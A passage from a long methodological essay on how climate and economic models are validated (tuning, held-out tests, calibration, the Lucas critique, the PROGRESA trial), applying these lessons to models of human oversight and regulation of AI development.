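Another reason it is awkward to ask whether observations confirm a climate model is that everyone knows the model is false. For example, it has to simplify clouds, because many are smaller than the blocks the program divides the atmosphere into. Lucarini (2011), in *Modelling Complexity*, points out that climate scientists would have no models left if they rejected every one that got a single observed quantity wrong.

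Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argues that a model's good fit to data may confirm a claim about what the model is adequate for, but not the model itself. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. In one of Parker's examples, a model of storm surge (the rise in sea level near a hurricane) is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their normal methods, can nearly always tell whether the surge will pass a dangerous height in the next 48 hours.

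On this definition, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the target. Very accurate equations can fail to explain anything if they are too complicated for the people who need the explanation. Errors that cancel may be acceptable, as long as they still cancel in the cases the user cares about.

When people can observe many uses of a model, they can test its adequacy directly. Climate scientists usually can't, because they run their models for several possible futures and at most one will happen. Parker recommends indirect tests in such cases, along with checks on the model's design and components. An indirect test examines how the model does in other situations, and the test is stronger when those situations are more like the intended use. A model of how radioactive material spreads may do well over flat ground and still be unreliable around a reactor in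 the hills.

Climate scientists have applied this approach to the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models. Weighting all the models equally would have produced estimates of future warming well above those from decades of earlier research. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

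The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that people often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for the purpose they care about, such as predicting warming within a stated margin. Katzav would instead ask whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that there is no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that a model's adequacy for it is easier to test.

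That answers the objection, but the easier purpose may not be the one that matters. When nobody has measured how two reviewers' errors are correlated, the two-reviewer formula is adequate for warning a company that 5% of faults could get past both, but not for deciding whether to hire a third reviewer if that decision depends on whether the true figure is 1% or 5%.

### Tuning a model to past warming

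Simulating the past is the most obvious test of a climate model, but modellers already know what answer they should get. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, describe in unusual detail how this knowledge shaped the climate sensitivity of a model at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Climate sensitivity is how much a model eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles.

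The previous version had a sensitivity of about 3.5°C and already warmed more over the twentieth century than the real world did. After the team found and corrected programming errors in it, the sensitivity rose to about 7°C, because low clouds over the tropics now disappeared too readily as the model warmed. The team then set a target of 3°C and adjusted settings such as how strongly small rising clouds mix with the air around them, checking the sensitivity after each change. The final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C and matched past warming very well.

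Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that nobody can treat this match as a purely empirical result, since the team knew what result it wanted and aimed for it.

Not every modelling centre tunes its model to twentieth-century warming. In a survey of 23 centres, 35% called that warming an important target during development and 30% did not consider it at all. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, disputes the claim that nearly all models have been calibrated precisely to the twentieth-century record. In the fifth round of CMIP, simulated warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, a spread far too wide for precise tuning.

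A model can also match the past for the wrong reasons. Greenhouse gases warm the Earth, while aerosols, small particles that come partly from industry, cool it overall. Scientists measure both effects as forcings, which are changes in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Aerosol forcing is very uncertain. The table shows two invented models. In both, greenhouse gases have added 3 units of forcing so far and will eventually add 6, while the cooling from aerosols falls by half.

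| | Cooling from aerosols so far | Warming per unit of forcing | Past warming | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 unit | 0.5°C | 1.0°C | 2.75°C |
| Model B | 1.75 units | 0.8°C | 1.0°C | 4.1°C |

Total past warming cannot distinguish these models. Any errors in them cancel only while greenhouse gases and aerosols increase together, and air-quality rules are likely to reduce aerosols. Mauritsen and Roeckner therefore call a match with the past necessary but not sufficient. They also found that if they had kept a high sensitivity and offset it with strong aerosol cooling, the model would have been too cold in the second half of the twentieth century. So the timing of the warming can help separate models that agree on the total, much as several patterns can separate agent-based models that agree on one.

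### Using the same data twice

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, quote a rule from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Under this rule, modellers cannot evaluate a model on the quantities they tuned, and closely related quantities provide only weak tests. But Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that under Bayes's theorem modellers can properly use the same data both to tune a model and to test it.

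Suppose two models each have one uncertain setting with four possible values, all equally plausible beforehand. The four values give the observed data probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% in model A, and 40%, 0%, 0% and 0% in model B. Calibration selects the value that gives 40% in each model, so the calibrated versions fit equally well. But the probability of the data under a whole model is the average over its four values, which is 20% for A and 10% for B. The data used for calibration therefore also support A over B by two to one, because B could have produced them with only one of its four values.

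Data can also favour a model because scientists had independent reasons to expect the settings that fit best. In either case, each observation enters the calculation once. Steele and Werndl do rule out counting it again afterwards. For example, a detective who suspects a guest because of an earring at the scene cannot then cite the earring as further evidence.

They find the same reasoning in published climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann compared simulations driven only by human influences with simulations that also included natural influences, such as volcanoes. They used the same past temperatures both to narrow the range of aerosol forcing and to conclude that the simulations with both kinds of influence were better. All of the best-fitting versions included both kinds.

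Steele and Werndl seem to be right about the logic, but it is little help to a reader who is shown only a tuned model. The calculation requires the model's fit at every setting, including the bad ones, and a judgment of how plausible each setting was beforehand. A reader who sees only the best versions of A and B sees 40% for each. If a team would have kept adjusting its model until it matched the data, a match was nearly certain whether or not the model was adequate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same is true of the AI-race model whose noise Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted to fit their participants.

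Cross-validation is a practical compromise. The modeller calibrates the model on all but one observation, predicts the one left out, repeats this for each observation and averages the errors. Every observation is used for both calibration and testing, but never for both in the same round. The standard method assumes that the observations are independent. Warm years tend to follow warm years, so annual temperatures are not independent, and neither are successive decisions by one reviewer.

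Past data, even when used well, may be weak evidence about the future. Steele and Werndl note that some climate scientists doubt whether past values constrain a climate nobody has experienced. Others worry that every current model leaves out some process that will matter later. Calculating how strongly the data support the current models overall would require the probability of the data under a model nobody has thought of.

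### Old projections and later temperatures

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compares 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with observations from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. This is a held-out test because temperatures measured after a projection's publication cannot have influenced it.

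A projection can be wrong because the model responds incorrectly to greenhouse gases or because its makers guessed future emissions incorrectly. To separate these errors, the researchers also compared how much each projection and the real world warmed for a given change in forcing. They divided the temperature change by the change in forcing, then multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the projected and observed values included zero.

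| Comparison | Consistent | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given change in forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. Its middle scenario, which Hansen and colleagues thought perhaps the most plausible, predicted about 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality. Adjusting for this (1.54 / 1.27) leaves roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. Part of that gap may come from a mismatch in measurements, because the model results use air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature at sea.

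Correcting a forecast after the event can look like making excuses, as when Engels and colleagues attributed the outliers in their overseers' scores to flaws in the general ratings. The climate correction is more convincing because estimates of the real forcing do not depend on the projections, and because the correction could make a projection look worse, as it did for one from 1970 that matched the observed warming but failed after the correction.

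That projection shows how errors can cancel. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the time the oceans take to warm, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. Together these errors produced about the right temperatures. Oreskes and colleagues warned that such cancellations are often impossible to detect, but a separate record of forcing revealed this one.

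Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both comparisons, so the rise from 10 to 14 does not show that the corrected projections were much more accurate. Part of the rise may come from wider margins of error, because past forcing is itself uncertain and wider margins make it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Still, 0.69 is far better than predicting no change, and the 1970s projections are impressive because many people then thought that the world had been cooling.

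The test supports using the models for some purposes but not others. A government comparing emission policies needs to know how much warming follows from a given amount of forcing, and most of the old models were adequate for that. But Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 would have misled someone planning for the actual temperature of 2017. The test also covers only global average temperature. Steele and Werndl note that models that simulate temperature changes well can be wrong by several degrees about the temperature itself in many regions.

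A model of human review could make similar conditional predictions. It might predict the share of dangerous actions that get through for a given number of escalations, and a company would separately record how many escalations occurred. If the prediction failed, the company could tell whether the model was wrong about the reviewers or only about the workload.

### Testing a method on a model's own data

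Scientists can estimate climate sensitivity from temperature records, but they can't check the estimate against the Earth's true sensitivity because nobody knows it. They can instead test the estimation method on a climate model whose sensitivity is known. They add some measurement error to the model's output, treat the result as observations, and see whether the method recovers the right number.

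Climate scientists call this a perfect-model test because the model, by construction, perfectly describes the world that produced the data. Researchers who combine observations with models to make forecasts call it an identical-twin experiment when the same model produces both the artificial observations and the forecasts.

In an inverse problem, one works backwards from effects to causes, for example from measurements at the surface of the body to what lies inside. Researchers who work on these problems have a harsher name, "inverse crime", for testing a method on data generated by the same model that the method uses to interpret them. The method then does much better than it would on real measurements, because the test doesn't expose the model's errors.

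For example, suppose a method for estimating warming per unit of forcing assumes that warming follows forcing at once, as the models of the 1970s did. A program with the same assumption, set to warm by 0.8°C per unit of forcing, produces 2.0°C of warming from 2.5 units. The method divides the warming by the forcing and recovers 0.8 exactly, which corresponds to about 3.0°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Now suppose the data come from a world with the same sensitivity, where the oceans have so far delayed 40% of the warming. The same forcing has produced only 1.2°C, so the method gives 0.48, or about 1.8°C for a doubling.

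These tests are the closest precedents for simulations in oversight research that share the assumptions of the method they test. If a method fails on data that satisfy all its assumptions, it is very unlikely to succeed on real data. The tests can also show how many observations a study needs, or which of two methods wastes less information. They cannot show whether the shared assumptions are true, and it is wrong to report them as if they could.

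It is also reasonable to compare one model with another when the second model is what one wants to know about. Sornette and colleagues accept checking a fast, approximate program against a slower, more detailed one, as long as someone has tested the detailed one against observations. Similarly, the Hamburg team needed weeks or months to measure their model's sensitivity properly, so they estimated it overnight from a version without a working ocean. At one stage the quick method gave nearly 5°C, and a full run gave 4.8°C. This comparison tested the shortcut, which could have failed, but it gave no evidence about the Earth's sensitivity.

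Researchers studying tired reviewers could use both kinds of check. Before planting dangerous actions in people's queues, as Turan proposes, they could simulate reviewers who follow Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 and see whether their statistical method recovers that number. If it needs 10,000 planted actions, they would need to redesign the study. To avoid the inverse crime, they could then simulate reviewers who follow the S-shaped curve of Zhang and colleagues and see what the method estimates when its assumption is false. It would be dangerous to use the method on real reviewers if it estimated a capacity with high confidence for simulated reviewers who have none.

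### Agreement among models that share code

Thirty climate models that predict similar warming may not provide thirty independent pieces of evidence. A Sandia report, quoted by Sornette and colleagues, calls it "improper and dangerous" to validate codes by comparing them with each other. Agreement between models is still some evidence if each was likely to be right and they could easily have disagreed. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how independently their developers worked.

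Climate models often have parts in common. Two successive versions of the Hamburg model use the same atmospheric program and have the same sensitivity of about 2.8°C. A table listing both would show two models agreeing, but they agree because they share that program. The earlier version also contained programming errors. Any other centre that had borrowed the faulty code would have reproduced those errors, and its results would have seemed to support Hamburg's.

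Models can share assumptions without sharing code. Most of the 1970s projections took their climate sensitivity from other models, such as those by Manabe and Wetherald. The 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested include three scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model, so the 14 successes are weaker evidence than successes from 14 separate models would be.

The formula that reduced Kohli's nine AI judges to about two independent ones shows how quickly shared errors limit a group of models. If the errors of 30 models have an average correlation of only 0.1, the models are worth about 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 7.7 independent ones. At the same correlation, 300 models are worth about 9.7, and adding more can never raise the figure above 10. A narrow range of predictions from a large group may therefore reflect what the models have in common.

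According to a paper quoted in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Six Tuning and Seasonal Contrasts* (2017), results from a group of climate models are hard to interpret when some have been tuned to past warming and others have not. The paper recommends that modelling centres document such decisions. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a model's match with past temperatures is surprising or a result of tuning.

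Agreement between models is most informative when they differ on the assumption in doubt. If models that treat clouds very differently predict the same warming, the prediction probably does not depend on how clouds are treated. Game-theoretic models of AI regulation rarely differ in this way on their payoffs, so a group that measured regulators' incentives independently would add more evidence than another calculation from the same payoff table.

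### Advantages that oversight models lack

Climate models start from physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold however much carbon dioxide the air contains. Scientists therefore have some reason to trust the models somewhat outside the range of past data. That reason is weakest where the models replace physics with adjustable formulas, as they do for clouds, and clouds accounted for the doubling of the Hamburg model's sensitivity. Models of oversight consist almost entirely of such formulas, because no known law determines how fast a reviewer's attention declines or what a regulator gains by enforcing a rule.

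Climate scientists also have long records. Mauritsen and Roeckner could compare their model with temperatures going back to 1850. Stainforth (2007) adds that the atmospheric parts of climate models began as weather forecasting tools, which greatly helped their development because forecasters could repeatedly improve a model and check its forecasts. By contrast, the records of AI code review that Yu and colleagues studied cover seven months, and the AI systems that people review change within that time.

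Finally, reviewers, companies and regulators may change the behaviour that an oversight model describes once they learn what it predicts, a problem that economists know well. A climate forecast doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. It may lead people to cut emissions, but scientists can estimate the forcing that actually occurred and correct for the difference.

Oversight researchers have an advantage over climate scientists because they can test some predictions much sooner. Hansen's projection could be tested this thoroughly only after about thirty years of observations. A company that predicts how many planted faults its reviewers will miss next month can check the result when the month ends, then make another prediction.

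## Economic models: unrealistic assumptions and policies that change behaviour

A company that forecasts how many faults its reviewers will miss next month assumes that they will keep working much as they do now, but a government planning regulation for AI developers has to predict how they will behave under a rule none of them has faced. Economists regularly deal with this problem when they advise on untried taxes, subsidies and regulations. Their models often contain assumptions that nobody believes, such as that families plan their whole lives without a mistake, and economists have argued since at least the 1950s about how much this matters.

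### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions. He held that the purpose of a theory is to predict things people have not yet observed, and that they should judge it by comparing its predictions with what they then observe. One of his examples is an expert billiard player. Someone could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player uses complicated formulas to work out the angles, although no player does so. The assumption works because a person whose shots did not usually match the formulas' results would not be an expert. He argued similarly that competition tends to remove businesses that stray far from maximum profit, so economists can assume that firms maximise profit even if their managers follow rules of thumb.

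This position is stronger than it may sound, because every model leaves things out. A false assumption is therefore not enough to reject a model, and we cannot tell how much the falsity matters by inspecting the assumption. The textbook formula for a falling body, for example, assumes a vacuum. Experiments showed that it works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Friedman also wrote that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Hoyningen-Huene thinks this notorious remark makes good sense given the influence of the sociologist Max Weber, whose "ideal types" are deliberately one-sided simplifications.

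Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, answers with the example of a used car. A buyer who only wants a car that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably still has reason to inspect the engine, because a test drive covers only a few roads on one afternoon and the engine may show how the car would drive on others. People who apply a theory in new circumstances have the same reason to look at its parts. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, adds that some assumptions concern the conditions of a test. If those are false, every result of the test deserves less weight, so even a Friedmanite has to check them.

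An untried policy is the hardest case for Friedman's view, because there is no record of predictions about it. His defenders can point to a model's record on similar policies, which Parker calls an indirect test. But someone has to examine the assumptions to decide which policies are similar. Turan's fatigue curve had no record of predictions either, and the best reason to doubt it came from examining its assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

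### Credible worlds and fables

Many famous economic models, such as George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, make no testable predictions. Suppose three owners value their cars at $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and buyers value each car 10% more than its owner does. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer 10% above the owners' average, or $2,200. The owner of the best car refuses to sell. Buyers now expect an average of $1,500 and offer $1,650, so the owner of the $2,000 car drops out too, and only the worst car is left.

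Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, asks what economists learn from such a story when no real market works exactly like this. He answers that the model describes an imaginary world that could be real. Someone who has studied housing in several cities may reasonably expect to find the same pattern in another, and Sugden thinks people reason in a similar way from a credible imaginary city to real ones. This describes well how readers of Akerlof or Schelling reason, and it explains why they can learn more from a model with three car owners than from a table of a million sales.

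For the analogy to be sound, the imaginary world and the real one must share the causes that produce the result, and nothing else in the real one can be strong enough to cancel them. In Akerlof's market, the causes are that buyers can't judge quality and sellers can't prove it. Credibility alone isn't enough, because a skilled writer can make a false story credible, and asking whether a model world seems real tests little more than face validity.

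Someone might use the model to argue that careful safety auditors will go out of business because AI developers can't tell them from careless ones. That argument needs evidence that developers really can't tell. If auditors' past failures are public, developers can use them to tell the difference, which removes the argument's main cause. If developers can tell and prefer careless auditors, the careful ones may still disappear, but publishing better information about auditors would make matters worse. Both explanations sound equally credible, so only facts about developers can show which one to act on.

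The political scientist James Johnson goes further than Sugden and compares formal models to Aesop's fables. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021) sets out and disputes his account, in which a model teaches a lesson but makes no predictions, is neither true nor false, and cannot be tested. The history of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives this account some support. Psychologists found that people in laboratories cooperate more than the game implies. Game theorists replied that the players must have had different preferences or misunderstood the rules, so the experiments had not tested the game. Johnson would say that the game teaches that people may fail to cooperate even when they would all gain by it, and that it was never a forecast. Its lesson has led researchers to study how real communities manage to cooperate.

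*Models, Conceptual and Predictive* replies that a model does make predictions, but only about what will happen if people have certain preferences and face certain choices. It also cites models whose makers tested them statistically, including a game of international crises with eight possible endings, from the status quo to war. It concedes that the disagreement is partly about words.

Apart from wording, the dispute is over whether anyone can check a model's assumptions without looking at the behaviour it predicts. If researchers infer what players wanted from what they did, they can explain any cooperation by saying that the players wanted something else, and no experiment can contradict the game. Fernández Domingos and Han set their players' earnings in pounds before the race began. Critics could still say that players cared about things besides money, but they would need separate evidence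 for it. The fable view reasonably describes what many models are good for, but a modeller who says that a model is only a fable can no longer claim that it supports a particular level of fines.

### Pfleiderer's filter

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes models that rest on assumptions with dubious connections to the real world but still influence views about the economy. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage in which Pfleiderer explains how this happens. An economist, Q, shows that certain assumptions imply a conclusion, X. Other people then write that "Q shows that X". When a sceptic questions the assumptions, they answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. By then people treat X as a plausible claim about the world, although nobody has offered any evidence for it.

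Pfleiderer proposes that before people use a model to understand the world, they compare its critical assumptions with what they already know. A model that fails this filter can stay on the bookshelf as an interesting idea, but nobody should base a policy on it. Passing the filter justifies a serious empirical test, but not yet belief in the model. The filter comes first because a clever modeller can find assumptions that imply almost any result, a practice Pfleiderer calls theoretical cherry-picking. The existence of a model for X is therefore very weak evidence for X.

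The filter is easy to apply to *Trust AI Regulation?*, the game by Alalawi and colleagues in which enforcement dies out. According to the abstract, the work shows that trustworthy AI requires regulators to have incentives to regulate effectively. The model assumes that many regulators copy whichever of their peers earn more. This fits badly with a country that has one agency, but the assumption is not critical, because a single self-interested regulator with the same payoffs wouldn't enforce the rules either. The critical assumption is that a regulator gets the same funding and nothing else whether it enforces or not. This is doubtful as a general rule, since regulators have legal duties and their leaders can lose their jobs after a scandal. So the recommendation does not pass the filter for regulators in general, though it may for an agency whose leaders face no such consequences. Alalawi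 and colleagues avoid making their model a chameleon by asking for real-world tests of its predictions, but someone who cites only the abstract could easily turn it into one.

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to rejecting models in advance. They would test them rigorously against data wherever possible, and they describe a method for doing so in macroeconomics. They have a point, because background knowledge can be wrong, and a filter based on it gives reviewers a respectable excuse for rejecting whatever surprises them. But models of most new policies can't be tested this way, because there is no data yet to test them against. For those cases, mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014), a blog post about an earlier version of Pfleiderer's paper, offers the sensible rule that assumptions matter more when the stakes are larger.

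### When developers learn the audit rule

A model that fits present behaviour perfectly can still fail once someone acts on it. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data partly reflect how people responded to past policies. When the policy changes, people respond to the new one, and the old relationships may no longer hold.

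In an invented example, an agency oversees 50 large AI releases and 50 small ones each year. It audits 20 of the 100 at random, and an audit always reveals whether the developer skipped the required safety tests. The fine for skipping them is $10 million, so with a 20% chance of an audit, the expected fine is $2 million. Developers skip the tests whenever doing so saves them more than $2 million. The savings are evenly spread between zero and $5 million for large releases, and between zero and $2.5 million for small ones. Developers therefore skip the tests for 60% of the large releases and 20% of the small ones.

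An analyst sees those two percentages in the agency's records and suggests using all 20 audits on large releases, where violations are more common. A model calibrated on the records predicts that the agency will catch 12 violations a year instead of 8. But once developers learn the new rule, those with large releases face an expected fine of $4 million and those with small releases face none.

| | Present rule | New rule, as the calibrated model predicts | New rule, after developers adapt |
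|---|---|---|---|
| Large releases that skip the tests | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Small releases that skip the tests | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Violations caught | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Violations not caught | 32 | 28 | 56 |

The analyst had accurate data and did the arithmetic correctly. A held-out test on last year's records would also have confirmed the model, because developers faced the same rule then. Some real developers would keep testing after audits stopped, because they care about safety or fear lawsuits, but any increase in skipped tests would make the forecast too optimistic.

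Lucas's remedy is to build the model from things the policy does not change. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this property structural invariance in *The Best of Both Worlds*, a review of economic models and randomized trials. They regard it as critical for evaluating a policy before anyone tries it. In the example, the violation rates depend on the audit rule, but the amounts developers save by skipping tests may not. An analyst who knew those amounts could have worked out the last column in advance.

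The agency's records do not show exactly how much developers save, only that 60% of those with large releases save more than $2 million. All of that 60% might save more than $4 million. In that case, the new rule would deter none of the violations in large releases, and 68 violations a year would go uncaught instead of 56. To find out, the analyst needs to see how developers behaved when the chance of an audit or the cost of testing was different. The savings may also change under the new rule, because a developer might respond by splitting one large release into three small ones.

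The Lucas critique, which says that forecasts based on past behaviour can fail when a new policy changes that behaviour, is probably the best argument for using games to study AI regulation. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, developers respond to enforcement, so the model at least includes this effect. But its payoffs are invented, so the response it calculates is not yet a forecast.

### Numbers borrowed from elsewhere

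Modellers who follow Lucas's advice still have to choose numbers for their models. In 1996 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published two very different views of how to do this. In *The Computational Experiment*, Kydland and Prescott described an approach they had made popular, in which economists build a small artificial economy, choose its numbers and run it to answer a specific question. Economists using this approach estimated that the postwar US economy would have fluctuated roughly 70% as much as it did if changes in technology had been the only cause.

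Kydland and Prescott called the choice of numbers calibration, but meant something narrower than fitting a model to data. They compared it to marking a thermometer. Its maker puts it in freezing water and then in boiling water, marks the two levels, and trusts the scale in between. Similarly, the economist chooses numbers so that the model reproduces known results, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, and then uses it to answer a question whose answer is unknown. Kydland and Prescott saw little point in testing statistically whether such a model is true, because everyone knows it isn't. They judged it by whether well-tested theory supported it and whether it suited the question.

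In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, Hansen and Heckman objected mainly to where calibrators got their numbers. Calibrators often took them from studies of individual workers or households, but Hansen and Heckman argued that economists have no stock of estimates that can be put into any model. For example, a study of how many more hours employed people work when wages rise does not show how total employment responds, because much of that response comes from people taking or leaving jobs. They also thought that matching a few known averages is too weak a test, and saw no good reason to exempt calibration from the usual standards of statistical estimation.

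Their worry about borrowed numbers also applies to reviewers. Suppose a study finds that reviewers miss half of all dangerous actions, and a modeller uses that figure to calculate how often one reviewer misses two in a row. Squaring the average gives 25%, which is correct if all reviewers have the same miss rate. But if half of the reviewers miss 10% and the other half miss 90%, the average is still 50%, while the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses both is half of 1% plus half of 81%, or 41%. The study's average is accurate, but the modeller also needs to know how much miss rates vary between reviewers.

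Kydland and Prescott compare calibrating a model to marking a thermometer at known temperatures. This method works when the known points lie on either side of the unknown one and the scale between them is even. Hansen and Heckman were right that users of a calibrated model have to show that these conditions hold. For most models of oversight, nobody has calibrated the model against even one known case.

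Robert Pindyck criticised climate-economy models more harshly in 2013. Governments use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in money terms from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, Pindyck concluded that they tell us "very little". One of his main criticisms concerned the damage function, the formula used to estimate how much output is lost to warming. He argued that modellers more or less make it up, because neither theory nor data determines its shape.

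Two formulas compared by the economist Martin Weitzman show how much this can matter. In the first, warming of T degrees Celsius leaves the following share of output:

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²).

The second damage formula adds (T/6.081)^6.754 to the denominator, where T is warming in °C. At 2.5°C, the two formulas give economic losses of 1.5% and 1.7%, a difference too small for any data to detect. At 6°C, they give losses of 8% and 50%. The estimate given to a government worried about extreme warming would therefore depend almost entirely on which formula the modeller chose.

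One reply is that governments can't avoid choosing a number. If an agency leaves the harm from carbon out of its calculations, it in effect sets the cost at zero, and a US appeals court told regulators in 2008 that, whatever the right value was, it wasn't zero. An explicit formula at least lets critics replace the part they dislike. Researchers have also begun to replace invented damage functions with ones estimated from data. Hsiang, Kopp and colleagues (2017) used the observed effects of weather on harvests, deaths, crime and other outcomes to estimate that each degree of warming would cost the United States about 1.2% of its output.

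That answers Pindyck's objection for modest warming. It is a weaker answer for the extreme warming that worried him most, because nobody has records of an economy at 6°C of warming. Without such records, a modeller can still report how much the estimated social cost of carbon changes when the formula changes, instead of giving a single figure to the nearest dollar.

### A forecast checked against a randomized trial

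Economists can sometimes test a model on a policy that was not in its data. In 1997 Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The payments rose with the child's grade, from 70 pesos a month in the third grade to 255 for a girl in the last year of junior secondary school. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to a control group, so that researchers could measure the programme's effect.

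Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict that effect without using data from any family that had received a payment. (They published a later version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), but the figures here are from the earlier one.) In their model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will go to school, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model using data from families in the control villages and from families in the other villages before the payments began.

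They learned about a school subsidy from families who had never been offered one by using children's wages, which differed between places and so changed what families gave up by sending a child to school. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos a month, its daughter could earn 500, and a subsidy would pay 200 if she went to school. The family would have 1,200 pesos if she studied and 1,500 if she worked. A family with an income of 1,200 pesos and a daughter who could earn 300 faces the same choice without any subsidy. If the model correctly describes how families like the second one behave, it should also predict what the first will do.

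The table compares predictions with results one year after the baseline survey. The effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted effect for three groups of unsubsidised children, and the trial's effect by three methods, such as comparing the two sets of villages or comparing the same villages before and after.

| Children | Predicted attendance with the subsidy | Actual attendance | Predicted effect, in percentage points | Effect in the trial, in percentage points |
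|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.9% | 74.4% | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15 who were behind but had finished sixth grade | 58.7% | 51.5% | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys aged 13–15 who were behind but had finished sixth grade | 66.7% | 58.3% | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

This is an impressive result for girls, but the predicted effect was too large for boys, and several times too large for boys who had fallen behind but finished primary school.

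The close match in boys' overall attendance is partly luck. In the control villages, where nobody received the subsidy, the model predicted 68.8% attendance for boys, but the actual rate was 72.5%. Its predictions were too low without the subsidy and slightly too high with it, so it exaggerated the subsidy's effect. The same happened with girls to a lesser extent. When Todd and Wolpin ran the model with and without the subsidy for the families who received it, the subsidy raised attendance by 11.7 points among girls and 12.1 among boys. The actual gaps between the two sets of villages were 7.9 and 3.8 points. Looking only at the attendance rates would therefore make the model seem better than it was.

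The trial was not very precise either. It compared 262 boys in the subsidised villages with 182 in the others. A rough 95% interval for the 3.8-point gap runs from about −4 to 12, and it would be wider if it allowed for similarities among children from the same village. Even the prediction of 12.1 is therefore only just outside the interval. Todd and Wolpin studied families without land, and note that among all families the effects for boys were larger and closer to those for girls. Some of the model's apparent failure may therefore be due to chance.

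This held-out test was not blind. Todd had already helped to write an assessment of the programme's impact in 2000, so the researchers probably knew roughly the right answer while they were building the model. The 2023 review discusses a proposal by Schorfheide and Wolpin to deal with this problem, in which a policymaker gives modellers only part of the data and keeps the rest to judge their forecasts. In the proposal's numerical example, the policymaker did best by holding back half of the sample and giving the modellers only the treated group or only the control group.

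After testing the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to predict the effects of policies that nobody had tried. They calculated that if Mexico stopped paying for the lower grades, where nearly all children attended anyway, and raised the other payments by 43%, the gain in schooling would be about a quarter larger for roughly the same money. They also calculated that giving families 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would have about a fifth of the programme's effect on schooling at nine times the cost. The trial tested neither claim. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, who built a quite different model from the same experiment, also found that moving the money to older children would raise their attendance considerably, which makes the first claim more believable. The second claim relies more heavily on the model, because the policy removes the condition that the test was about.

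Oversight researchers could copy this design. In the audit example, a developer who saves $3 million by skipping tests and expects a fine of $2 million has the same financial incentive to skip them as an unaudited developer who saves $1 million. An analyst could therefore use differences in testing costs to predict the effect of a new audit rule before it starts, just as the study in Mexico used differences in children's wages. The analyst would have to assume that a fine matters to developers only because of the money they lose. Todd and Wolpin's review discusses a similar assumption about welfare payments, which some people decline because they feel ashamed to claim them. Researchers can't measure the strength of that feeling using data on people who were never offered welfare. Similarly, they couldn't use records of unaudited developers to measure how much a company would spend to avoid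 bad publicity, but they could measure it with a trial that applied the new rule to some developers at random.

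## Field and laboratory trials of auditors and inspectors

The agency in the last example chose an audit rule and kept to it while developers adapted. Real inspectors adapt too, because they gain little by checking when nearly everyone complies. The inspection game is a simple formal model of how inspectors and the people they inspect respond to each other, and researchers have tested it on people in laboratories. They have also run large trials on working inspectors and auditors.

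### The inspection game

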